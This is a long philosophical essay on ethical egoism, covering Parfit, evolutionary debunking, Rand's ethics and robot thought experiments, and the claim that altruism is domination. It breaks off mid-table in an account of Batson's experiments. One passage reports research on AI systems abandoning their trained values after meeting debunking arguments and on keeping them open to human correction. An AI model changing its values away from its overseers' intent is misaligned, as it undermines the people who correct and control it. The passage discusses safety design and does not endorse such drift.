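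Alison Hills has answered both complaints. She argues that critics may rely on the premise as long as they did not infer it from the falsity of egoism, since it may be self-evident. As for disagreement, she thinks egoists seek knowledge, and so should suspend judgement when equally reliable people disagree with them. She thinks moralists mainly want to be able to work out true moral conclusions for themselves, which does not require them to defer to anyone. Shaver doubts that moralists care so much about working things out alone, since someone who could be sure of acting rightly only by consulting a "Moral Answers Machine" ought to consult it.

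Hills's answer to the first complaint doesn't depend on her answer to the second. Any valid argument against egoism must have a premise that egoists can reject, so we should ask which claim is easier to believe. The claim that a drowning child gives me some reason to help her is much more plausible than the claim that only my own benefit ever gives me a reason to act. Ewing's argument won't convert a determined egoist, but it gives everyone else good reason to reject egoism.

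### Self-defeat

Egoism seems to do badly even by its own standard, because people who always pursue their own good often fail to achieve it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines this objection.

1. People who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves often have worse lives than they would if they were disposed otherwise.
2. A theory fails if trying to achieve its aim makes people achieve it less well.
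3. So egoism fails.

Parfit accepts the first premise. His example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier at those times if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared much less about her books, and then she would find writing boring and be less happy overall. In another example, a driver who cannot lie convincingly has broken down in a desert. A stranger will rescue him for a reward, which the driver can pay only when he gets home. If the driver never does anything he expects to be worse for him, he will not pay once he is safe. The stranger can tell that he won't pay, and so leaves him in the desert.

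The second premise is mistaken. Egoism gives me the aim of making my life go as well as possible, but it doesn't require me to keep that aim in mind or even to act on it every time. Kate should keep her love of writing if it gives her the best life open to her. The driver should become someone who keeps his promises, if he can. Egoists must still say that paying once he gets home is a mistake, although he was right to become someone who would pay.

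This is odd but not contradictory. Parfit allowed that a theory might be true even if it recommended that people stop believing it. If a tyrant executed everyone who thought the Earth was round, people would be better off thinking it was flat, but it would still be round.

The prisoner's dilemma raises a different difficulty, because the group does worse when each member succeeds in doing what is best for himself. This does not refute egoism as a theory of individual rationality, since that theory gives each player his own aim, and defecting serves it. The problem is more serious for ethical egoism. If a morality is supposed to be a code that people can follow together, it is a serious fault that everyone would better serve his own interests if nobody followed it.

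Parfit's main objection to the self-interest theory is that a rational egoist thinks it matters *who* gets a benefit but not *when*. The egoist sees no reason to give up a holiday to pay for a stranger's operation, because the benefit would go to her. Yet he thinks he ought to give up the same holiday to pay into a pension if his life will go better as a whole. Someone who cares only about the present can refuse to pay into the pension on similar grounds, since the benefit would go to him at seventy and not to him now. The egoist cannot reply that only the size of a benefit matters, because then it would not matter who received it either. Parfit concludes that the self-interest theory is an unstable position between impartial morality and the present-aim theory, open to attack from both sides.

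David Brink has replied for the egoist that compensation makes the difference. The person who pays into the pension will later draw it, whereas a person who pays for a stranger's operation may get nothing back. This reply works only if being the same person is what matters, and Parfit argued that it isn't. Suppose surgeons destroy my body but transplant half of my brain into another body, and the patient who wakes up has my memories, character and goals. It seems reasonable for me to care specially about him, and to say that he is me. Now suppose they put each half into a different body. I have the same grounds for caring about both patients, but I cannot be identical to both, because they will live separate lives. The grounds for my concern must therefore be the psychological connections between us, not identity. I am only weakly connected to the old man who will draw my pension, so I may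 have little reason for special concern about him.

An egoist can appeal to overlapping chains of connection. I may remember almost nothing of being six, but at twenty I remembered being twelve, and at twelve I remembered being six. If such chains are enough, the old man I will become still has a special claim on me. Parfit could reply that young people sometimes dread turning into someone they would now dislike, and see no reason to make sacrifices for that person. Other people do care about such distant selves, and Shaver thinks the argument settles nothing because these intuitions conflict. Parfit has shown that concern for the whole of one's own life needs its own defence, but he has not ruled one out.

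### Evolutionary debunking

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's evolutionary argument, which they published in 2012 to break Sidgwick's tie between egoism and impartial benevolence, has three premises.

1. Natural selection would have led people to believe in egoism whether or not it was true.
2. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that it seems true to them does not support it.
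3. Natural selection does not explain the belief in impartial benevolence in this way.
4. So the intuitive appeal of impartial benevolence can support it, while that of egoism cannot.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad (2024) illustrate the second premise with an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might be true by coincidence, but you no longer have grounds for it.

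Roger Crisp questioned the first premise in 2012, arguing that selection favours devotion to relatives rather than to oneself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2014 that caring for one's family leads to much the same conduct as egoism, and to very different conduct from utilitarianism. Shaver, who reports the exchange, answers that family devotion and egoism still sometimes conflict, and that being close to a discredited view does not discredit egoism. He also cannot think of a plausible argument that derives egoism from a duty to one's relatives, so discrediting that duty would not weaken the case for egoism.

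Natural selection also probably didn't need people to hold *beliefs* about egoism, since hunger and fear make them look after themselves anyway. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend the belief that pain is bad in the same way, arguing that it gave our ancestors no advantage because people are already motivated enough to avoid pain. An egoist can use the same defence. If that defence fails, the third premise is in doubt, because utilitarians also need to believe that pain is bad. As it stands, the debunking argument does not break the tie, though it gives anyone who finds egoism obviously true a reason to be less sure.

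Losing confidence in egoism can matter to people who have to choose values for an AI system. Dale and Saad point out that many proposals for aligning AI take human preferences as the target, and that debunking arguments cast doubt on some of those preferences. Suppose a designer thought egoism 40 per cent likely to be true, and a debunking argument lowers this to 20. If she weighs moral theories by their probability, she should now give self-interest less influence over the system's goals. If she instead follows only the theory she finds most credible, the argument makes a difference only if that theory was egoism and no longer is. Dale and Saad also suggest that a procedure for combining many people's preferences might exclude those that rest on debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. A similar case could be made for discounting a person's preference that his own interests should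 outweigh everyone else's. Such a discount would matter little for a personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user, but a great deal for a system that could shape the future of humanity.

An AI system could also change its values when it encounters such arguments. Dale and Saad describe a system that learns in training to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins. It might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. A system that first encounters these arguments after its release might abandon values it had in training. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because their premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a capable system might infer from the gap that someone was hiding something.

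Dale and Saad therefore want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, and to remain open to correction by human overseers. An unjustified change of values could make a safe system dangerous, but even a justified one would not by itself make a dangerous system safe. They propose giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In the test they sketch, copies of one language model play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. All three receive made-up evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and if the rules require unanimity, a single vote against prevents the killing.

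## Rand's argument that selfishness is a virtue

In "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand (1964) tried to derive egoism from facts about living things. The essay began as a 1961 lecture at the University of Wisconsin and takes its title from Objectivism, her name for her whole philosophy. Before asking which values people should have, she asks why they need any. Her answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Something can be a value only to an agent that acts to gain or keep it and that faces an alternative.
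2. The fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence.
3. Only living things face that alternative, because only they must act in particular ways to go on existing.
4. So only living things have values, and the ultimate value of each is its own life.
5. Human beings survive by reason, which they have to choose to use.
6. So each person ought to live rationally, for his own sake.

A plant grows towards the light automatically and an animal follows its senses, but a hungry person has to work out which berries are poisonous and how to grow crops. Rand thought that people need a code of values because they don't automatically know what is good for them, and that ethics is that code. The chief virtues in her ethics are rationality, productiveness and pride, by which she meant the ambition to perfect one's own character. She considered selfishness a virtue because, in her sense of the word,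 it consists in pursuing what the life of a rational being requires. She believed this argument solved the problem of how facts can imply anything about what people ought to do.

### From life to value

Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, objects that the first premise assumes what many of Rand's opponents deny. Moore thought that some things are simply good, without being good *for* anyone. Ole Martin Moen's *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012) explains that Rand rejected this because she thought we form the concept of value by watching creatures pursue things, as a cat pursues a mouse, and that it makes no sense to speak of values without such creatures. But the way people acquire a concept need not limit what it applies to, since we learn about heat from things we can touch and later discover that stars are hot too.

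Huemer also doubts that a value requires an alternative. If I am certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever I do, the money will still be good for me.

Huemer objects to the third premise because lifeless things also stop existing. He gives the example of a house he saw destroyed by fire. The matter in the house survived, but so does the matter in a corpse. Rand could answer that an organism, unlike a house, has to keep acting to last. Huemer replies that a storm cloud also disperses unless it takes in more water vapour. Rand's defenders can fairly answer that a hungry dog looks for food, whereas a shrinking cloud does not look for moist air. But a robot vacuum cleaner, which isn't alive, also corrects for a threat to its own operation when it returns to its dock with a low battery.

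The fourth step is harder to defend. Rand defines a value as whatever one acts to gain or keep. By that definition, another drink is a value to an alcoholic even though it may be very bad for him, so the definition covers what creatures pursue, whether or not it is good. Organisms also pursue more than their own survival. Rand explains in a footnote that an amoeba's processes are "goal-directed" only in that their nature is to preserve its life. Huemer points out that living processes also produce body heat and offspring, and that natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, so if biology gives it an ultimate goal, reproduction seems a better candidate than survival.

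Moen accepts much of Rand's account. He agrees that life makes values possible, that values exist only for living agents, and that living consists partly in pursuing them. But he denies that these claims show life to be the *ultimate* value. I have to be alive to listen to music, but I may want to be alive partly so that I can listen to it.

### The immortal robot

Rand supports the link between life and value with a thought experiment. She imagines an immortal, indestructible robot that moves and acts but that nothing can affect. She concludes that it could have no values because, with nothing to gain or lose, it could have "no interests and no goals".

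Huemer thinks Rand's description of the robot leaves out everything important. If the robot is not conscious, he agrees that it has no values, but the reason could be its lack of consciousness rather than its immortality. If it is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, their absence could explain why it has no values. If nothing can affect the robot at all, it cannot even perceive its surroundings. A fair test would change only its mortality, so Huemer imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants to learn philosophy. It is hard to believe that nothing could be good or bad for this robot.

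One could reply that an indestructible being could not have feelings, because pleasure and pain exist to guide organisms towards survival. Moen answers that feelings without a purpose are still possible. He also gives the case of a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for five dollars before an operation. If she refuses, the nurses will strap her down, the operation will go just as well, and she will suffer no lasting psychological harm. Her choice does not affect her survival, but she clearly has a reason to pay.

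Some of Rand's admirers also reject the example. Gennady Stolyarov, who accepts most of her principles, argues in an essay for the technology think tank IEET that an indestructible robot with human abilities could still enjoy art, inventions and games. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* (2011) replies to such objections that Rand did not think immortality possible. An immortal being, in her sense, would not need to do anything to stay alive, whereas anything complex enough to think and move will always need energy and face some danger. But Rand uses the robot as evidence that value depends on the possibility of death, and it is poor evidence, whether or not anyone could build one, if a lack of feeling would explain the robot's lack of values equally well.

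The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) argues that real robots can "quite straightforwardly" have values, because damage can stop them from performing their function. A follower of Rand might reply that only things that keep themselves going have values. That would exclude a server maintained by technicians, but not a Mars rover that turns its solar panels to the sun and shuts down its instruments to save power. Moen denies that vulnerability is enough for having values. On his view, if a robot can avoid destruction but cannot feel happiness or suffering, its actions only move things about, and it has no reason to care whether it continues. An agent therefore does not gain an interest in staying on just because people can switch it off.

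Backups make Rand's criterion harder to apply. Suppose engineers save a copy of an agent every night and can restore it on another machine. The copies need storage and somebody could delete them, so the agent is not immortal in the Atlas Society's sense. But if the engineers do all the upkeep, nothing the agent does affects whether it goes on existing. Rand's argument then seems to imply that the agent has no values, and that it would acquire some if the engineers put it in charge of its own backups. This is odd, because an agent that can suffer has something to lose whoever maintains its backups, and it is hard to see how a new duty would give an agent that can't suffer something to lose.

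In "On the Randian Argument" (1971), the best-known academic criticism of Rand's ethics, Robert Nozick asked why the immortal robot in Rand's argument could not read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on its values. Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, answered in a 1977 letter to Nozick that the website Check Your Premises later published. He thought the robot's movements would have effects but no goals, because their outcome would make no difference to it. Suppose the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks. Binswanger asked what, apart from its designers' wishes, would make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. A beating heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, and we call pumping its function partly because the body needs the blood to circulate. He thought nothing comparable was true of the robot.

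But we can also tell the piles from the footprints by changing the conditions and seeing what the robot does. If we pave the ground so that the robot leaves no footprints, it carries on as before. If we scatter the stones, it collects them again, and if we block its path, it goes round. We can predict all of this from the hypothesis that it aims at piles, without referring to life. We can even predict from the library-copying agent's goal that it will accept its own shutdown if another program would do the job better.

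Binswanger could reply that such predictions describe what a machine will do but don't show that anything is at stake for it. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it he would concede that a machine can have goals without interests, and Rand denied that machines have either. People in the way of a powerful machine would be no safer if it had nothing to gain. And if the machine has no interests, Rand's argument gives it no reason to be selfish.

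### The choice to live

Rand did not think anyone has a duty to live. As Binswanger explains in the letter on Check Your Premises, every "must" in her ethics depends on an "if": you must eat if you want to survive, and work if you want to eat. The choice to live comes before morality, so it makes no sense to say a person ought to make it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand's claim that morality depends on the choice to live leads to a dilemma. If people ought to choose life, Rand has started from an "ought" instead of deriving one from facts. If the choice is not a moral one, suicide can never be wrong, however cowardly or irresponsible the motive. A suicide bomber would also do no wrong by killing bystanders, since he has chosen death and needs no code for living.

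Moen considers four attempts by Rand's defenders to show that the value of life binds everyone:

- Douglas Rasmussen holds that life is valuable because of what it is, whether or not anyone chooses it. Moen replies that this is only biology. The fact that our bodies work to stay alive does not show that we ought to.
- Nathaniel Branden argues that we contradict ourselves if we value anything without taking life as our standard, because life makes valuing possible. Moen answers that we need only value life to some extent. A hedonist can prize it as a condition of pleasure.
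- Irfan Khawaja compares the value of life to the law of non-contradiction, which people must rely on even to argue against it. But someone who puts pleasure first does not thereby rely on the claim that life comes first.
- Allan Gotthelf says that the choice to live precedes every standard, so that it makes no sense to call it "optional". Moen thinks that people plainly can choose another ultimate end, and that they don't die of it. Kantians and utilitarians stay alive.

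Nozick had raised a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he asked why choosing to live should commit me to my own long-term survival rather than to the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Rand would answer that any other ultimate end, if I followed it consistently, would lead to my death. Binswanger adds in his letter that nobody has "spare time" from the business of living, because whatever does not support a person's life uses energy and resources that could have supported it.

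Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to preserve a medieval church she will never visit. Binswanger would have to say that the gift either serves her life in some way or works against it. She might reply that she gladly accepts a slightly lower chance of reaching ninety to save the church. Almost everything she does may affect her survival, but it does not follow that she should judge everything by that effect. Binswanger also thinks that her wanting the church saved does not prove it is a value, since her desires come from earlier value judgements. But on his own account, the choice to live has no prior justification either.

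Moen proposes to rescue Rand's theory by making happiness, rather than survival, the ultimate value. If survival were the ultimate value, a condemned prisoner should prefer crucifixion, which takes two days, to a lethal injection that takes ten minutes. A person with two years to live should spend three quarters of her salary on a nauseating medicine that would add two or three months. Most people would choose the shorter, happier life in both cases. Moen finds support in Rand's remark that happiness can be the purpose of ethics but not its standard. People can enjoy things that ruin them, so they may become happier by aiming at what their lives require, as an archer aims above the bull's eye to hit it.

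This theory is more plausible because we don't have to *choose* to regard suffering as bad for us, so even the suicide bomber cannot easily opt out. But it now rests on the difference between happiness and suffering instead of the difference between existence and non-existence. It also gives little support to egoism, because other people's suffering is bad for them in the same way.

### Survival or flourishing

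The fifth premise is true if it means that people who never think will soon die. Huemer points out that people who are only fairly rational often live long lives, so at most we should conclude that one ought to be generally rational. A careful thief may also reach old age. Rand answers that thieves live off people who produce, and that the proper standard is "man's survival *qua* man", meaning survival as a rational being over a whole lifetime.

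Huemer and Moen both think that the argument shifts here from the difference between being alive and being dead to the difference between better and worse ways of being alive. A person who tried to live as a snail would die, but one who lives by cheating may survive. Rand could say that cheating is not proper to a rational being, but she would then need a test of what is proper. If the test is survival, the cheat may pass it. If the test is whether a life is proper to a rational being, the definition is circular.

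Rand's defenders disagree about what she meant. On the debate site Cato Unbound (2010), Rasmussen calls the survival reading "most implausible", because living always means living as a particular kind of thing, which for a human being means flourishing. Binswanger argues more modestly in his letter that each person's goal is their own life, but they cannot foresee all the consequences of their actions. They therefore need general principles about what human life requires, much as they rely on general facts about health to look after their own. This is a good reason to follow principles in most cases, but not when someone knows that breaking one would benefit them.

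Huemer thinks that the flourishing reading of Rand is more attractive as ethics, but that the survival reading fits her attempt to start from facts alone. In remarks that Econlib (2010) quotes, he says that he would not have admired *Atlas Shrugged* if its heroes had been centenarians studying actuarial tables to extend their lives. But we have to rely on moral intuition to know which lives count as flourishing, and Rand thought she had made such intuition unnecessary.

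Binswanger also argues that theft cannot be a correct moral principle, because moral principles apply to everyone and theft can support a person only while others produce. His letter defends this argument against Nozick's complaint that it is hard to make precise. He restricts it to fundamental principles, presumably because dentistry also works only if other people grow food. But a thief who asks what serves *her* life is asking about the actual world, where other people do produce, and if theft would fail once everyone adopted it, that gives her a reason to hope that others don't steal.

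Huemer thinks the worst gap in Rand's argument is at the last step. Even if my life is the only thing that is ultimately good for me, and yours is the only thing that is ultimately good for you, I could still conclude that I should serve everyone's life. To conclude that I should serve only mine, I must assume that people should do only what is good for themselves, which is egoism. In a 2010 Cato Unbound exchange, Huemer says Rand's premises about reason become relevant only once she has established egoism, which he thinks she presupposed. A defender could answer that if every value is a value *for* someone, your life is a value for me only when it benefits me. But Ewing's drowning child is a counterexample, since her danger gives me a reason to save her whether or not I benefit.

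### Traders and the two applicants

Rand held that the interests of rational people do not conflict, provided that nobody wants what he has not earned. Such people deal with one another as traders. They exchange value for value, voluntarily and when both parties judge that they will benefit, so nobody has to sacrifice himself or anyone else. Rand applied this principle to love and friendship as well, where we give affection in return for the pleasure we take in another person's virtues.

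Voluntary exchange often benefits both sides, and Rand is right that specialisation and shared knowledge let people live far better than they could alone. But people also compete for things they cannot share. In *The 'Conflicts' of Men's Interests*, Rand discusses two men who apply for the same job. She says that wanting the job does not prove that it is in a man's interest to get it. A business can offer jobs only if it can choose among applicants, so both men benefit from the competition, including the one who loses this time. Neither may demand a job without considering what makes jobs possible. And if the employer chooses rationally, the winner has earned the job and taken nothing that belonged to the loser, who needs a job but not this one.

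Neera Badhwar, a philosopher sympathetic to much of Rand's work, is unconvinced by Rand's claim that the interests of rational people do not conflict. In Cato Unbound's *The Conflict of Rational Interests* (2010), she describes two equally good candidates for a job, neither of whom wants anything unearned. The one who loses spends several years in a job so awful that it takes the joy out of work. Her second example is a husband and wife whose careers would go best in different places, but who also want to live together and want each other to succeed. Rand's claim treats rational wants like true beliefs, which must all be consistent with one another, but Badhwar sees no reason why wants should be. A rational person can make the best of a conflict without pretending that it never existed.

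A simple example shows what Rand gets right and what she gets wrong. Suppose the good job is worth 10 units to each applicant and the awful one is worth 2, and the employer tosses a coin because the applicants are equally qualified. Before the toss, each can expect 6 units on average. If no firms offered jobs, each would get less than 2, so both have good reason to support the competition. But after the toss, the loser is 8 units worse off than if the coin had landed the other way. The applicants' interests therefore conflict over the result, even though both benefit from the system. If one of them could secretly rig the toss, he would go from an expected 6 units to a certain 10. Rand forbids this because honesty is one of her virtues, but as an egoist she has to show that the dishonesty would harm him more than it benefited him.

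### Egoism with rights

Rand's theory differs from standard ethical egoism in two main ways. A standard egoist can accept any theory of self-interest, but Rand judges a person's interests by what a rational life requires, not by what the person wants. The bigger difference is that Rand forbids initiating physical force against anyone. Standard egoism requires robbing a pensioner when the robbery would be profitable and undetectable, while Rand's rule prohibits it. She thinks the only proper job of a government is to protect people from such force. In *Honoring Ayn Rand*, Eric Mack (2004) describes her as holding that individuals should neither accept sacrifices of their own well-being nor impose sacrifices on others.

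Rand bases her argument on the claim that every human being is an end in himself. Huemer asks what this can mean in her theory. If Smith's life is an end only for Smith, then Jones has no reason not to use Smith as a means to his own ends. If Smith's life is an end without qualification, Jones has a reason not to sacrifice it, but he also seems to have a reason to promote it, in which case egoism is false.

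Some defenders try to derive rights from self-interest. Econlib (2011) describes a debate in which one of them argued that each person should respect others' rights because living in a society that respects rights is in that person's interest. The article calls this a fallacy of composition. Everyone at a concert may see better if the whole audience stays seated, but anyone who stood up alone would see better still. In Cato Unbound's *Rand's Philosophic Thought* (2010), Rasmussen instead regards rights as rules for living among other people and doubts that respecting them is one of the virtues that make up a flourishing life. This avoids the concert problem, but then rights do not get their authority simply from being part of each person's own good.

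Rand must therefore either show that robbing the pensioner would always harm the robber more than it helped him, even if he had no witnesses and felt no remorse, or forbid the robbery even when he would gain from it. If she chooses the second option, she has to accept that people sometimes have a duty that does not serve their own interests.

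## The claim that altruism is domination

Rand thought that altruism was mistaken about what people owe each other and, worse, that some people use it to rule others. The bluntest version of this charge is that altruism is domination. That slogan has no known author, but several writers have defended parts of it, and they disagree about who dominates whom.

One person dominates another if he has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if he never uses it. A landlord who can evict a tenant whenever he likes dominates her, however kind he is. Exploitation, by contrast, means gaining unfairly from someone's vulnerability. The landlord does not exploit his tenant if he charges a fair rent. A man who charges a lost hiker everything in her wallet for water does exploit her, although he has no power over her once she gets home.

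People who say that altruism is domination may mean any of three things:

- Helpers are really seeking power.
- Those who preach self-sacrifice live off those who practise it.
- Help puts the person who receives it in the helper's power.

Suppose a nurse works unpaid overtime because her managers keep telling her that a good nurse puts her patients first. If they say this to save on wages, they are exploiting her. Her patients may also depend on her so heavily that they are afraid to complain about her, which gives her power over them. Both can be true, but neither is evidence for the other. Nor does either show that she wants to dominate her patients, since she might do so without wanting to, or want to and fail.

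### Power as the motive for helping

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes connected charity with power in chapter 9 of *Human Nature* (1650). He thought a man has no better proof of his own power than finding that he can satisfy other people's desires as well as his own, and that charity consists in this thought. He included parents' love for their children and the help people give to their followers. He did not count most gifts to strangers as charity, because people give them in exchange for friendship or, out of fear, for peace. He defined pity as imagining that another person's misfortune will happen to us, and said we pity the innocent more than the guilty because what happens to an innocent man could happen to anyone. Hobbes ended the chapter by comparing life to a race with no goal except being in front, in which charity is carrying along someone who holds on to you.

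These remarks leave some doubt about whether people help *in order to* feel powerful or merely feel powerful when they help. But Hobbes also wrote in *Leviathan* that nobody gives "but with intention of good to himself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Nietzsche, in *The Gay Science* (1882), extended the idea to harm. In section 13 he describes benefiting and hurting people as two ways of exercising power over them, which is all we want when we do either. In his view, we hurt people to make them feel our power, because pain, unlike pleasure, makes them ask where it came from. We are kind to people who already depend on us, because strengthening them strengthens us and shows them the advantages of being in our power. He explains self-denial the same way, since someone who feels that he possesses the truth will give up a great deal to go on feeling superior to those who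 lack it.

Nietzsche thought that hurting others is usually less pleasant than benefiting them, is a sign of lacking power, and exposes us to revenge, so he did not mean that kind people are secretly cruel. He says the choice between a slow, safe increase in power and a sudden, dangerous one is a matter of taste.

### Those who collect the sacrifices

The German philosopher Johann Caspar Schmidt, who wrote as Max Stirner, was more interested in people who ask others to be unselfish. *The Ego and Its Own* (1845) opens with his complaint that everyone expects him to serve some higher cause, such as God's, humanity's or his country's, but never his own. He argues that these masters are egoists themselves. In his account, God serves only his own cause, and humanity lets individuals wear themselves out in its service and then discards them. Patriots die in battle, and their nation keeps the profit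 and offers them a few words of thanks. A sultan claims to sacrifice himself for his people but jails anyone who refuses to belong to him. Stirner decides that he would rather be an egoist himself than keep serving these great egoists.

The sultan is the clearest exploiter in this list, because he is a person who gains from other people's obedience. A nation has no welfare apart from that of its people, so when a patriot dies for his country we have to ask which people gained. They may have been ministers who wanted a pointless war, or his own children.

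J. L. Walker wrote in an introduction to the English translation of Stirner's book that people who believe nobody will be kind or just without a sense of duty are indirectly confessing that they want others to live for them. Some probably do, but a woman may also want drivers to have a sense of duty because she cares about other people's children.

Rand comes closest to claiming that altruism is domination in *The Soul of an Individualist*, a courtroom speech from her novel *The Fountainhead* (1943). The speaker, Howard Roark, is an architect who blew up a housing project because others altered his design. He divides people into creators, who live by their own thinking, and "second-handers", who live through other people. He says second-handers invented altruism and have used it as "a weapon of exploitation" by teaching creators that they exist to serve. But Roark denies that we must choose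 between sacrificing ourselves and dominating others. He thinks a true egoist does neither, because he does not need to use anyone. Tyrants are not egoists, on his view, because they depend on their subjects as much as a beggar depends on passers-by.

In his speech, Roark uses "altruism" for both sides of exploitation. He describes the man who lives to serve others as a slave, but he also groups the altruist with the gangster and the dictator. The slave who practises self-sacrifice is rarely the same person as the dictator who demands it.

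The novel's villain, Ellsworth Toohey, is an architecture critic who wants to rule. He confesses this to Peter Keating, whose life he has ruined, and explains his method, which is to tell people that they must live for others. Nobody can fully do this, he says, so everyone who accepts the ideal feels guilty, loses self-respect and becomes easy to command. Toohey adds that wherever there is sacrifice, somebody is collecting the offerings, and that the man who preaches it "intends to be the master".

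Toohey is a fictional character, so his confession is evidence only of what Rand believed about such people. Some real preachers of sacrifice fit the description, such as cult leaders who live in luxury on their followers' wages. But his general rule is false. A newborn baby benefits from its parents' service without being their master. A campaigner may live on bread and lentils so that she can send money to a famine, and urge others to do the same, without receiving any of what they give.

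### What Rand was attacking

Rand defined a sacrifice as giving up something one values for something one values less. A mother who buys food for her hungry child instead of a hat for herself makes no sacrifice if she values the child more than the hat. A man who spends a fortune to cure the wife he loves makes no sacrifice, because her survival matters more to his happiness than anything else the money could buy. He would make a sacrifice if he let her die and used the money to save ten women who meant nothing to him, which Rand thought altruism required.

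So Rand would approve of much of what most people consider altruistic, but she would call it selfish. In extracts that the Ayn Rand Institute has collected, she says the question about altruism is not whether you should give a beggar a dime but whether you have a right to exist if you don't. She even thought altruism had destroyed real goodwill by teaching people that to value someone else is to lose something themselves. She therefore cannot agree with Nietzsche that benevolence is always an exercise of power.

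Stirner would have rejected Rand's ethics too. Leopold explains in *Max Stirner and Perfectionism* that Stirner did not think human nature could show anyone how to live. Stirner wrote that he was a human being just as the earth is a star, and that it would be ridiculous to give the earth the task of being a thorough star. He accused the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who had put human nature in God's place, of founding a new religion with a harsher master, since one's own conscience is harder to escape than a distant God. Rand's standard of survival as a rational being also asks people to live up to a human essence, so Stirner would presumably have accused her of the same thing. He called himself neither good nor bad, but Leopold argues that he still had an ideal of character, though not one derived from human nature.

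Nietzsche would have objected to her starting point, the value of staying alive. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he says that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the results. He would also have objected to a ban on force that protects the weak and the strong equally. Nietzsche's view also differed from Stirner's. Clark points out in *Max Stirner's Egoism* that Nietzsche wanted people to strive towards a higher kind of individual, which Stirner would have regarded as another ideal set above the person who actually exists.

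### The combined argument

Someone who wanted to defend the slogan could combine these writers' claims as follows:

1. Whoever helps other people is really seeking power.
2. So those who urge everyone to be altruistic are seeking power too.
3. People who accept altruism give up their own interests whenever others need something, and feel guilty if they refuse.
4. Anyone who can make people feel this way can control them and live off them.
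5. So altruism is a means by which some people dominate and exploit others.

The meaning of "altruism" shifts between the second step and the third. The first premise is about people's motives when they help, while the third is about people who accept the doctrine of self-sacrifice. The driver who slows down near playing children has the motive but has not accepted the doctrine. If "altruism" means the motive throughout, the third premise is false. If it means the doctrine throughout, the first premise is unnecessary and the conclusion does not apply to the driver.

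The first premise also makes the third harder to believe. If everyone who helps is seeking power, so are the followers who hand their savings to a cult leader. A defender who replies that the followers act from guilt, or because the leader has deceived them about their own interests, gives up the first premise, because people who give from guilt are not giving to gain power.

Even without that premise, the narrower claim that the doctrine of self-sacrifice helps exploiters is plausible. In one of the Ayn Rand Institute's extracts, Rand's associate Leonard Peikoff describes how the doctrine can justify force. If my time morally belongs to others, I wrong them by keeping it for myself, and they may take it from me. Rulers have demanded terrible sacrifices in the name of the common good, but also for glory, land and revenge, so Rand exaggerates when she has Roark say that every major horror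 of history was committed in the name of an altruistic motive.

A doctrine can be true even if exploiters find it useful. Its usefulness to them also doesn't show how often givers become victims, which depends on whether givers can stop giving to people who take advantage of them. Whether gifts put recipients in the giver's power is a separate question. The claim that helpers are really seeking power is about motives, and philosophers and psychologists have tested it directly.

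### Butler's reply to Hobbes

In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), Butler accepted that ambition often passes for goodwill and that goodwill is often mixed with pleasure in feeling superior. But he denied that love of power could explain all goodwill, and gave three reasons.

- We often want something good for a person we cannot help, and are glad when somebody else provides it. If my old teacher is ill in a distant country and her neighbour finds her the right doctor, I am delighted, but I have exercised no power.
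- We prefer to help one person rather than another even when helping either would show the same amount of power.
- If goodwill were only delight in power, it would be the same motive as cruelty, since hurting people shows power too. It would be a mere accident, of no interest to the helper, that one makes people happy and the other makes them miserable.

Hobbes could partly answer the point about preferences, since helping my own children or followers may strengthen my side more than helping strangers would. But this doesn't explain why I would rather visit a dying friend, who can never do anything for me again, than a dying stranger. His account of pity doesn't explain the case of the teacher either. Fear for myself might explain why her illness upsets me, but not why her recovery pleases me when I am in no danger of catching what she had.

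Nietzsche accepted the conclusion that Butler found absurd, that kindness and cruelty have the same aim. He could say that most people are more kind than cruel because cruelty is riskier and less pleasant. But his theory has trouble explaining why a woman would give anonymously to a hospital abroad. The patients will never feel her power, so he would have to say that she gives to feel it herself. Suppose she learns years later that the hospital never existed. She got all of the feeling she supposedly paid for, yet she will think she has been cheated. The natural explanation is that she wanted the patients to get better.

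Butler thought that whether goodwill exists is a question of fact. He proposed to settle it by examining our own feelings, listening to what other people report, and comparing many actions of the same kind in different circumstances. Two and a half centuries later, psychologists began to vary the circumstances deliberately in experiments.

### Batson's experiments

Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, tested whether people help in order to stop their own distress at seeing someone suffer. If so, they should help less when they can easily leave.

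In the first experiment, 44 female students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she did a memory task. Elaine was an actress on videotape, and the shocks were not real. On the tape, she reacted badly to the shocks and explained that she had once been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining trials.

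To raise or lower empathy, the researchers showed each observer a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either very similar to the observer's or very different. They also told some observers that they had to watch only the first two trials, and others that they had to watch all of them. Each group had eleven observers, and the table gives the percentage who offered to take the shocks.

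| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed different (low empathy)** | 18% | 64% |
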